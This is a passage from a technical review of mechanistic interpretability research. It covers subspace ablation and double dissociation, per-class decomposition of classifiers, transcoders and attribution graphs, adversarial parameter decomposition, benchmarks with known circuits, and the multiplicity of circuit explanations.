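If removing a part harms one ability and spares another, the first ability may just be easier to disrupt. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region harms only the first ability and damage to another region harms only the second. In many networks, removing individual neurons doesn't produce a double dissociation, because the same neurons contribute to both abilities.

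Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that this is the wrong place to stop. They distinguish three levels at which a network can be modular:

- **Neurons.** Each function has its own set of neurons.
- **Rotated subspaces.** The functions share neurons, but after a rotation of the activation space each one has its own set of coordinates.
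- **Linear subspaces.** Separating the functions takes a more general linear map, which may also stretch and skew the space within limits.

Suppose one task needs a quantity a, another needs a quantity b, and two neurons have activations a + b and a − b. Switching off either neuron damages both tasks. A rotation can still separate the quantities, because half the sum of the activations is a, half the difference is b, and these two directions are at right angles. If the activations are instead a + b and b, the first minus the second gives a, and the second gives b. These two directions are not at right angles, so giving each quantity its own coordinate requires a linear map that is not a rotation.

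To find such a map, Saha and colleagues train it so that one block of the new coordinates is sufficient for task A and another for task B. Everything else goes into a third block, the residual. They then set one block to zero at every moment while the network is running, convert the coordinates back into neuron activations, and measure accuracy on both tasks. They score the result with a double-dissociation index:

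DDI = max(min(target losses) − max(side losses), 0).

The target losses are the drops in accuracy on the task that each removal should harm, and the side losses are the drops on the other task. In one experiment, networks judged either the motion or the color of a stimulus, with 87.2 percent accuracy on each. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on motion and 3.6 on color. Removing the color block lowered it by 31.4 points on color and 2.6 on motion. The index is the smaller target loss minus the larger side loss, or 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing between two answers gives 50 percent accuracy, so the highest index to expect here is about 0.37. Only linear maps reached 0.278, while neurons and rotations both scored close to zero.

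Saha and colleagues' main result concerns small networks that each learned eleven tasks, including pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had found that such networks form clusters of specialized neurons with some activation functions but not with tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues compared tanh networks with networks that use softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU.

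| Level | DDI, softplus network | DDI, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

So a network can look completely unmodular when its neurons are examined one at a time and still have largely separate subspaces for two tasks. Saha and colleagues used the motion and color networks to test whether a flexible enough map could produce a dissociation anywhere. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, while the trained maps scored 0.26.

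However, 0.47 is the highest score among all the subspace sizes and distortion limits tested, and it comes from two tasks chosen because they have no computation in common. When one task was the other with an added delay or a cue to ignore some of the stimuli, the best index in tanh networks was 0.002 or less. Even in the motion and color networks, removing the residual block lowered both accuracies to about 72 percent, so the two tasks also depend on something they share. The abilities people care about in a language model, such as writing code and finding security flaws in code, probably overlap much more than pointing away from a stimulus and comparing two stimuli do.

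These ablations all used recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, with only 256 neurons. The paper's abstract says that functions in vision and language models also dissociate "under subspace ablation", but the experiments on those models measured retrieval. Saha and colleagues looked up each image's nearest neighbors using only the style subspace or only the content subspace, and counted how many shared its style or its content. In Swin-Base, an image model, neighbors in the linear style subspace matched the image's style 16 times as often as neighbors in the content subspace did. The ratio was 7 for rotations and 1.1 for sets of neurons. The pattern was similar when they separated grammar from meaning in three language models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. In the ResNets, a family of image models, style barely separated at any level.

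Retrieval shows that a subspace contains information, but the model may not use it. In the motion and color networks, an older method finds a single direction in the activations that explains 77 percent of the variance in motion strength, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this gap between containing information and using it, and suggest testing next whether removing the content subspace harms object recognition but spares texture judgments.

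### Dividing a classifier into one part per class

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, try something closer to modular validation. They ask whether a trained classifier can be replaced by several smaller networks, one for each class, that together give the same answers. For each class, they copy the network and learn which half of its neurons can be removed, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. Each reduced copy scores the input for its own class, and the highest score decides the answer.

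A successful decomposition has to satisfy a "contract" with three conditions:

- **Agreement near decision boundaries.** The combined parts may disagree with the original network on at most 10 percent of borderline inputs. These are the fifth of all inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest logits.
- **Low overlap.** For any two parts, the number of neurons in both, divided by the number in at least one, must not exceed 0.5.
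- **Real reduction.** Every part must leave out at least 30 percent of the neurons.

The first condition focuses on borderline inputs because a decomposition that changed half of the borderline answers and no others would still agree with the original on 90 percent of all inputs. The second condition rules out trivial solutions. A standard pruning method disagreed with the original on only 1 percent of borderline inputs, but its parts were nearly identical, with an overlap of 0.994.

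| Network and task | Borderline disagreement (limit 0.1) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, DBPedia (encyclopedia entries, 14 classes) | 0.0521 | 0.3629 | Met |
| BERT-small, AG News (news articles, 4 classes) | 0.2125 | 0.3950 | Not met |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | Above limit | Within limit | Not met |
| DeiT-small, CIFAR-10 | Above limit | Within limit | Not met |

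Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely keep their decision boundaries when decomposed, while vision models often do not. They suggest that language models store what distinguishes each class in fewer, more separate places. But one of their two language tasks, AG News, failed with more than twice the permitted disagreement, and both vision networks used the same set of photographs. One success in two language tasks and none in two vision networks is very weak evidence that the two kinds of model differ. The number of classes, the subject matter or the amount of pruning could matter just as much, and Lee and colleagues say that only a controlled study could explain why AG News failed.

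The successful case is also less modular than it sounds. Each part keeps half of the neurons. Two random halves would share a quarter of all the neurons and together cover three quarters, an overlap of one third. The largest overlap on DBPedia, 0.363, is only slightly higher, so the parts are about as distinct as random halves. They are not identical copies, but the classes are far from having separate sets of neurons.

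### From location to validation

Checking a component can mean locating it, describing what it does, testing whether it is correct, or using it to infer the behavior of the whole. Ablation is mainly useful for locating components, and it works well for this when researchers control how much they remove and remove suspected backups together. The best example is the double dissociations in recurrent networks, which identify a subspace that is necessary for one task but largely unnecessary for another.

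In the work on counterweights, a line that correctly predicts a neuron's contribution at new doses partly describes what the neuron does, beyond showing that it matters. The line doesn't explain how the neuron computes its response or what the neuron does in other tasks.

None of these experiments has a separate standard for whether a part is correct. The recurrent networks' tasks have right answers, but those experiments measure the accuracy of the network that remains after the removal. Lee and colleagues compare their parts with the original network, so a part that reproduces one of the original's mistakes passes.

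Their success on DBPedia also shows that a decomposition can work as a whole even if one part, tested alone, would exceed the 10 percent limit. The part for one of the 14 classes disagreed with the original on 51 percent of borderline inputs, compared with about 7 percent for a typical class. The combined classifier still met the contract because the scores from the other parts outweighed the errors.

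## Splitting a language model's weights and activations into parts

An ablation removes a part that someone has already chosen, so its result depends on that choice. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. When a test fails, the description or the split may be wrong. Attention heads are no better than neurons as units, because both are polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

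Most researchers have looked for better units in the activations, but a newer line of work splits the weights.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features, is itself a small network. In its simplest form, it takes the activations x and computes

f = max(0, Ex + b) and x̂ = Df,

where E, b and D are learned numbers, f lists the strengths of the features, and x̂ is the copy. Training minimizes

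|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

so the autoencoder pays for copying badly and also for using features. In the earlier example of French text and dogs, an autoencoder could learn the two ReLU readings that separate the features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

An autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder is trained to approximate the computation by predicting a block of neurons' output from its input, again with only a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) found that transcoders trained on models with up to 1.4 billion weights were at least as sparse, faithful and easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders.

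*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extended earlier work with the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. This shortens explanations because a feature that would otherwise recur in several layers appears only once. The paper's largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

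### Attribution graphs

Researchers can replace the blocks of neurons in every layer with transcoders and leave the attention heads unchanged. The result, called a replacement model, is easier to study than the original network. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it before studying a particular prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original model's run, and at each layer they add an error term for whatever the transcoders missed. If a block outputs 10 and the features supply 7, the error term is 3. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but Shi and colleagues point out that this is because the error terms absorb everything the transcoders miss.

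After the freezing, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and words of the prompt:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the predicted word. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, arrows lead from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G, and from those to a feature that promotes "DAG".

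Full graphs can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behavior explained by about 20 percent, but hundreds of nodes often remain. The graphs also leave out why the attention heads attended to particular positions, because Ameisen and colleagues held that part of the computation fixed. They tested the graphs by altering features inside the original model, and the effects mostly matched the graphs qualitatively.

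### How much behavior the stand-ins preserve

The harder test is to run the replacement model without corrections. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the test to words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so that easy words did not inflate the figure. Barez and colleagues, reviewing the field in late 2026, still put agreement at about 50 percent. Agreement can be far higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent for a model with 0.6 billion weights, on prompts from its own study of how models handle stored memories.

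Two other scores measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features rather than error terms. Completeness measures the share of each node's input that comes from features or words of the prompt. The replacement score counts only whole paths from the prompt to the prediction that never pass through an error term. The best of four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.902 for completeness but 0.617 for replacement, averaged over 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for two other models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

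Small losses multiply along a path, so the scores should differ. If 90 percent of the influence survives each step, only 59 percent survives five steps. Modular validation needs the whole path, so the lower score is the relevant one.

### The same answers by a different route

A stand-in for a network may give the right answers but compute them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows that, in a small model built from logical operations, cross-layer transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps.

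Suppose a network's first layer computes a, which is 1 if x and y are both 1, and its second layer computes b, which is 1 if a and z are both 1. A faithful transcoder has one feature for a and another that combines a with z, and both are active when x, y and z are all 1. A different transcoder has an early feature that detects all three inputs and writes both a and b, plus another early feature that detects x and y without z and writes only a. At most one of these is active at a time, so the penalty on active features favors this version, and its outputs are always right. But it no longer computes b from a. If all three inputs are 1 and someone sets a to 0, b becomes 0 in the real network but stays at 1 in the transcoder. Lange and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models.

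Transcoders can also learn to compensate for one another's errors. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by training transcoders on a four-layer language model to preserve the model's final predictions. They measured damage to the predictions by the rise in the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. A rise of 0.2 means the probability of the correct word is about 18 percent lower, and a rise of 3 means it is about a twentieth of what it was.

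Some of these transcoders were trained with every layer receiving the original model's activations. When they were tested the same way, the loss rose by as little as 0.18, but when each layer received the output of the transcoders before it, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Other transcoders were trained on one another's output. With those inputs the loss rose by as little as 0.32, but with the original model's activations it rose by 1.6 to 2.2. These transcoders had adapted to particular errors in the earlier layers, much as sub-model B in the toy climate model was tuned to offset A.

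Transcoders trained one layer at a time come closest to modular validation. Inserting one transcoder raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four times the single-transcoder increase would be 0.52 to 0.76, so the combined error was roughly the sum of the individual errors or somewhat more. That is tolerable for a decomposition method, at least in a four-layer model.

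Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether transcoders find the network's own parts. They built an alternative to transcoders by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer and applying a learned linear correction to their output. Transcoders reproduced each layer's output more accurately, but the alternative kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders capture therefore makes little difference to the model's behavior.

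They also compared how the real layer and the transcoder would respond to small changes in their input. The transcoders scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Features that closely copied a single neuron accounted for nearly all of that score, and the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder with a million features from a different random start, only about 22,000 of the features reappeared. That is close to the 20,480 units the layer already had, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

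The other features still have some use, since many of them respond to a specific two-word phrase, which neurons in these models almost never do. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

### Dividing the weights

In a project led from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq and colleagues split a language model's original weights into pieces that add up to the original. Their method, called adversarial parameter decomposition, avoids building a stand-in with a different design.

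Each layer of a transformer multiplies its input by several tables of weights, or matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces and a leftover:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

A rank-one piece, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix, measures how far the input x points in one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u, giving the output (v·x)u. If v is (3, 4), u is (1, 2) and the input is (1, 1), the piece measures 3 + 4 = 7 and outputs (7, 14). A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Adding the leftover Δ to the pieces gives the original matrix exactly, and training keeps Δ small.

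There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which the model needs only a few pieces at a time. Each piece gets an importance score g at each position in a text. A score of 1 means the piece has to stay, and a score of 0 means that removing all or part of it should not change the output. A second neural network predicts the scores from the original model's activations. Going by its published dimensions, this network has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Researchers can check the scores by removing pieces, but nobody has explained how the network arrives at them.

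To run a check, the program multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with g = 0 can have any strength, and one with g = 0.3 can fall to 30 percent but no lower. The program then runs the model with the masked pieces and compares its predictions with the original ones. The masked-reconstruction loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

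D = Σ p ln(p/q),

summed over all possible next words, where p is the original model's probability for a word and q is the masked model's. D is 0 when the predictions are identical.

Training adjusts the pieces and the scores together, while the original weights stay fixed. It lowers D for random values of r and for values an optimizer chose to maximize D. A penalty on the scores pushes as many of them as possible toward 0. A second penalty applies to pieces that the model needs very often, because such a piece may be doing two unrelated jobs.

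### Pieces that cancel

Removing all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once and checking whether the output changes would be simpler, but this can miss pieces that matter if their contributions cancel. For example, if two pieces contribute +5 and −5 to an output of 10, removing both leaves the output at 10, even though removing either one alone would change it.

| Pieces removed | Output |
|---|---|
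| None | 10 |
| Both | 10 |
| Only the +5 piece | 5 |
| Only the −5 piece | 15 |

A researcher who only tested removing both pieces together would see no change in the output, score both 0, and leave them out of the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same under every combination of full and partial removals, so both pieces count as important. The same rule covers backup components, which a researcher can remove one at a time, but not together, without changing the output.

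No one can try every combination, since even 100 pieces have more than 10³⁰ subsets. Random trials are a poor substitute because their removals tend to offset one another. With 100 pairs of pieces that contribute +5 and −5 to the output, drawing every mask at random between 0 and 1 would typically change the output by about 20, while removing all the −5 pieces and keeping all the +5 pieces changes it by 500. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use an optimizer to search for the worst removals, adjusting the masks step by step to increase the change in output.

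### What the pieces recover

They applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights that they had trained themselves. They allowed for 38,912 pieces across its 24 matrices, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 pieces (2.1 percent) at any one position in a text.

Their summary measure is "pretraining compute recovered". The original model's loss fell steadily as it trained, so they can find the point in training when it equalled a stand-in's loss. If the original had used 12 percent of its training computation by then, the stand-in recovers 12 percent. The table's last column converts the loss into the typical probability given to the right next word, relative to the original model.

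| What stays in the model | Loss | Compute recovered | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% | 99% |
| Needed pieces, with the others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% | 88% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% | 79% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% | 73% |

Compute recovered is a severe measure because models improve quickly at first and then slowly, so a small shortfall in loss corresponds to a large share of the training. Recovering 12 percent therefore does not mean that the pieces explain 12 percent of the model's behavior. With about 2 percent of its live pieces in use at each position, the model still gives the right word roughly four fifths of the probability it normally would. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4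 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features recovered 10 percent. They caution that the comparison assumes the two models were trained about equally efficiently.

The table also shows a problem with explaining the model piece by piece. Adding back all the supposedly unneeded pieces lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72, so together they matter. Bushnaq and colleagues could have trained the needed pieces to score almost perfectly without the others, but they regard this as a form of cheating, because such a score would not mean that the pieces captured more of the original computation.

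The search for harmful removals gave worse results. It could weaken only pieces that the scores had marked as at least partly unneeded.

| Steps in the search | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model chooses among 50,277 words and word fragments, and giving them all equal probability would produce a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. The longer searches therefore made the model far worse than random guessing. The optimizer also had to use the same setting of r for a given piece in all 128 test texts, so the failures probably don't come only from quirks of individual texts.

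Other evidence favors the pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues doubled or quadrupled the number of pieces they allowed for, the number in use barely changed, whereas transcoders keep splitting their features as they grow. When the team masked only the blocks of neurons, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three settings where the transcoders had done poorly. Individual pieces also have recognizable roles. In one layer, several attention heads attend to recent words, and removing a single piece that spans those heads sharply reduced that attention. A researcher who removed one head at a time would remove only part of this mechanism.

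But the pieces vary with the random start of training. Across runs, the best-matching pieces had an average similarity of only 0.28, on a scale where identical pieces score 1 and untrained pieces score 0.01. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored higher, though their scores compare single directions rather than whole pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case the differences between runs matter less than they seem to.

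### Six pieces or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that would still produce this prediction, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other two make a pronoun more likely after the verb "lost". With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The same set works for "The lady lost".

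The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they do not include the mechanisms that hold back competing answers. A search of only four steps found removals among the other pieces that cut the probability of "her" below 0.0005. When Bushnaq and colleagues required the set to withstand such removals, it grew to 150 pieces, and even then the removals found by the search could lower the probability to 0.443.

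The six-piece version outperforms the original, which is a warning sign because a faithful copy's predictions should be as uncertain as the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits, which also looked for small sets of parts that were enough to produce a behavior. They traced only the main pathways in the 150-piece set.

### When explanations add up

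Understanding a whole network requires combining explanations of many predictions, and Bushnaq and colleagues argue that robust removal makes this possible. They illustrate what can go wrong without it by describing a worthless decomposition. For each text in the training data, someone invents a piece that gives the right output, then scores that piece 1 on that text and 0 on all others. Keeping only the piece needed for each text reproduces the model perfectly on the training data, but the pieces amount to a lookup table that can be made without examining the network.

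The rule about combinations excludes this trick. If the explanation of text x₁ uses the set of pieces S₁, and the explanation of x₂ uses S₂, a model containing both sets should still give the right answer on each text:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂ together),

and likewise for x₂. This follows if the pieces that only x₂ needs are harmless on x₁ in any combination. In the lookup table, they would interfere. The condition is close to what modular validation requires, because it allows results about separate sets of parts to carry over when the sets are joined.

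Requiring robustness to every possible removal would be too strict. In a network with superposition, thousands of inactive circuits may each add a little noise. If 10,000 circuits each add either +0.01 or −0.01 at random, most of the noise cancels and the total is typically around 1 in magnitude. If an optimizer then removes every negative contribution, the total becomes about +50, which could change the output even if the decomposition is sensible. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest making sure that a decomposition is robust to the removals people would realistically make when studying or editing the model.

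That suggestion is reasonably encouraging for combining explanations. Someone who joins S₁ to S₂ isn't choosing pieces to do harm, and joining the explanations of enough texts eventually includes every live piece, which gives a loss of 2.72. Intermediate combinations probably work too, but this needs direct testing, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose aiming the search at sums of pieces that other texts need. The suggestion offers less assurance about untried inputs, since a rare input could make the model depend on an unusual combination.

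Editing a piece tests whether it does what it appears to do. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one piece that was active before emoticons so that the model would complete them with the letter "o". The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples got the same result with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning disrupted the model's behavior on unrelated text more than the edit did. They say they picked this task because it looked easy.

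### How many interactions there are

Even a correct list of pieces would leave their interactions to explain. The 9,972 live pieces form

9,972 × 9,971 / 2 ≈ 49.7 million

pairs, far too many for people to study one by one. The 205 pieces in use at a typical position form only 205 × 204 / 2 = 20,910. That is still a lot for a single word, but it is about 2,400 times fewer, and automated tools could work through it.

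This reduction applies to one position at a time. The model uses different pieces for different words, so a few thousand words could in principle involve every pair of pieces, although in practice the most common pieces would keep recurring. A general account of the model therefore depends on how many pairs interact strongly enough to matter.

Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how strongly the pieces that feed the neurons interact. For each pair, they multiplied the degree to which the two pieces act on the same neurons by a measure of how strongly both are in use at the same time, then scaled the result so that each piece's interaction with itself was 1. Most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores came from groups of related pieces, or from a few pieces that interact with nearly all the others. This pattern is favorable for decomposition because researchers could study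 each group separately and treat the few widely connected pieces as exceptions.

The estimate doesn't show how much any interaction changes the model's output or what form the interaction takes. Similarly, an arrow in an attribution graph made from the pieces shows how strong an influence is on one prompt, but not how that influence would change on another. The pattern was also weaker in one of the four layers, which had many more strong interactions than the others and only 848 live pieces, compared with their 1,943 to 3,709. Bushnaq and colleagues think that layer's decomposition may have gone wrong.

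## Networks whose parts are known or built to be separate

Bushnaq and colleagues split their model into parts but had no correct split to compare theirs with. Nobody has one for any language model trained in the ordinary way. Lange and colleagues could tell that a transcoder's steps were wrong only because they already knew the steps of the small logical network it imitated.

Researchers used to test circuit-finding methods on circuits that people had worked out by hand, such as the one in GPT-2 small for sentences about Mary and John. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object that working out circuits by hand is laborious and that the people doing it may have been wrong. The alternative is to put a known circuit into a network and see whether a method finds it.

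### Putting a known circuit into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. It turns steps that work on each position of a text separately into blocks of neurons, and steps that gather information from other positions into attention heads.

One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. A block of neurons writes 1 wherever the letter is x and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers over the text up to that point. For the text "xacx", the neurons write 1, 0, 0, 1 and the head outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Each variable has a place in the residual stream that nothing else uses. An interpretability method that produces a different description of this network is wrong.

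These networks are unrealistically tidy. Gupta and colleagues note that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they contain no superposition. Lindner and colleagues made theirs somewhat more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which caused the networks to drop unnecessary features and store less important ones in superposition.

For InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers, Gupta and colleagues instead set the weights by training but keep the circuit fixed. They assign each variable in a program to a component of a new transformer, then swap the variable's values between two texts. If the program reads "xacx" but takes its x-markers (0, 0, 1, 1) from "aaxx", its output changes to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. They train the transformer to give the same output when the assigned component's activations are swapped in the same way.

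This alone would allow components outside the circuit to affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the activations of those components too, and penalize any change in the answer. The 16 networks in their main evaluation passed both kinds of swap every time on the validation data. But some answers changed when the team set outside components to zero, which they admit may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true". This is only weak evidence against the circuits, because Ahmad and colleagues' dose calculations showed that zero is an unreliable replacement value.

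### How well methods find known circuits

Methods for finding circuits typically rank the connections between components by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on InterpBench. The best were ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, and a method that estimates the same effects from gradients. ACDC clearly outperformed a competitor that earlier tests, which relied partly on hand-made circuits, had not clearly distinguished from it.

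Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a neural network to recognize circuits in other networks. Its median score was 0.946 on 16 networks held out from training, and another method they adapted scored 0.950. Even with a score of 0.95, most of the top-ranked connections may not belong to the circuit. If 10 of a network's 1,000 connections form the circuit, about 50 outside connections rank above each circuit member on average.

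Describing what the parts do is harder than finding them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 known circuits with a total of 163 components. The agents ran experiments on each component, then assigned it one of five roles and described what it did. The best agent named the right role 79 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common role. The best score for the written descriptions was 0.59 out of 1. An agent identified the whole network's task in 83 percent of cases, but the agents had seen example inputs and outputs, so they could have inferred many tasks without looking inside. These agents used language models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

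Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on such small networks is unlikely to succeed on a large language model. But a failure can be ambiguous, because the gradients in these networks were very small, which may have hurt some gradient-based methods. The gradients were small perhaps because the networks had been trained to perfection. Somewhat reassuringly, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes ordinary language models, also ranks gradient-based estimates among the best ways to find circuits. For those models, it has to score circuits by how well they reproduce behavior, because the true circuits are unknown.

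### Many explanations of one network

Perhaps an ordinary network has no single circuit to find. Consider a network that should answer yes if exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. The network has four neurons:

a = max(0, x − y), b = max(0, y − x), c = max(0, x + y), d = max(0, x + y − 1).

It answers yes if a + b + c − 2d is more than 0.5.

| x, y | a + b | c − 2d | Whole network | Answer |
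|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Either pair of neurons, a and b or c and d, still gives every answer correctly when the other pair is deleted. Alone, a and b check for "x without y, or y without x", while c and d check for "at least one, but not both". The labels are ambiguous too. Neuron c can be 0, 1 or 2, so it could mean "at least one input is 1" or "both are 1", depending on which values count as on. In the full network, either label is consistent with all four answers, because a and b already determine them.

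Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried every circuit in it and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then found 45,543 ways to label the neurons in these circuits as logic gates so that each gate's value followed from the gates before it, an average of about 536 per circuit.

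They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that responded to swapped values the way the algorithm's variables would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second.

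These totals partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues counted. If a circuit works and ten other connections can be added to it in any combination without changing its answers, that makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 working circuits that differ little in substance. The more troubling result is that two different algorithms passed the same causal test. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Large language models learn many tasks, so they may allow fewer alternative explanations than these toy networks, but nobody can count the explanations in a large model to find out.

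### Stricter tests or several good explanations

One reply is that the tests were too weak. In the example above, suppose both inputs are 0 and someone sets a to 1. The network now outputs yes, but an explanation that includes only c and d predicts no. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that, for a network with two redundant pathways, intervening on each component rules out every explanation except the one that includes both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two pathways are equally small.

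Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers should have to justify leaving a component out. InterpBench applies this idea by making swaps outside the circuit, and Bushnaq and colleagues apply it by searching for harmful removals. The drawback is that explanations get larger. The one for "The princess lost her" grew from six pieces to 150.

The other, more pragmatic reply is that if two explanations both predict a network's behavior and let people control it, it may not matter which is right. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Williams and colleagues are similarly pluralist and see no need for one true decomposition.

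The comparison with physics holds only if the explanations also agree on new inputs. When the example network receives x = 2 and y = 0, which it was not designed for, a + b is 2, which means yes, while c − 2d is 0, which means no. The whole network outputs yes, so the explanation based on c and d is wrong here, even though it was correct on all four original inputs. Validation is always for a stated use, and several explanations can each be good enough for that use, but this gives no assurance outside it.

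### The same problem in language models

Three studies from 2026 looked for this ambiguity in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five models with up to 1.4 billion weights, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones, and the researchers could exchange internal activations between the two cases. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The differences between these circuits therefore seem harmless.

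Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method instead of the words and reached a much less reassuring conclusion. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John, and turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers matter and how widely the work is spread. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, two chosen at random disagreed 73 percent of the time. The most common statement was that the work happens in early layers, and the next most common was that it happens in late layers. The circuits also behaved differently from one another, so they were not just versions of the same mechanism.

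Some of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only the layers of equal-sized circuits, the disagreement rate fell to 27 percent. The rate for random circuits of the same size was 38 percent, so the methods did better than chance, but two careful analysts still could not count on agreeing. The study covers only one model and one task.

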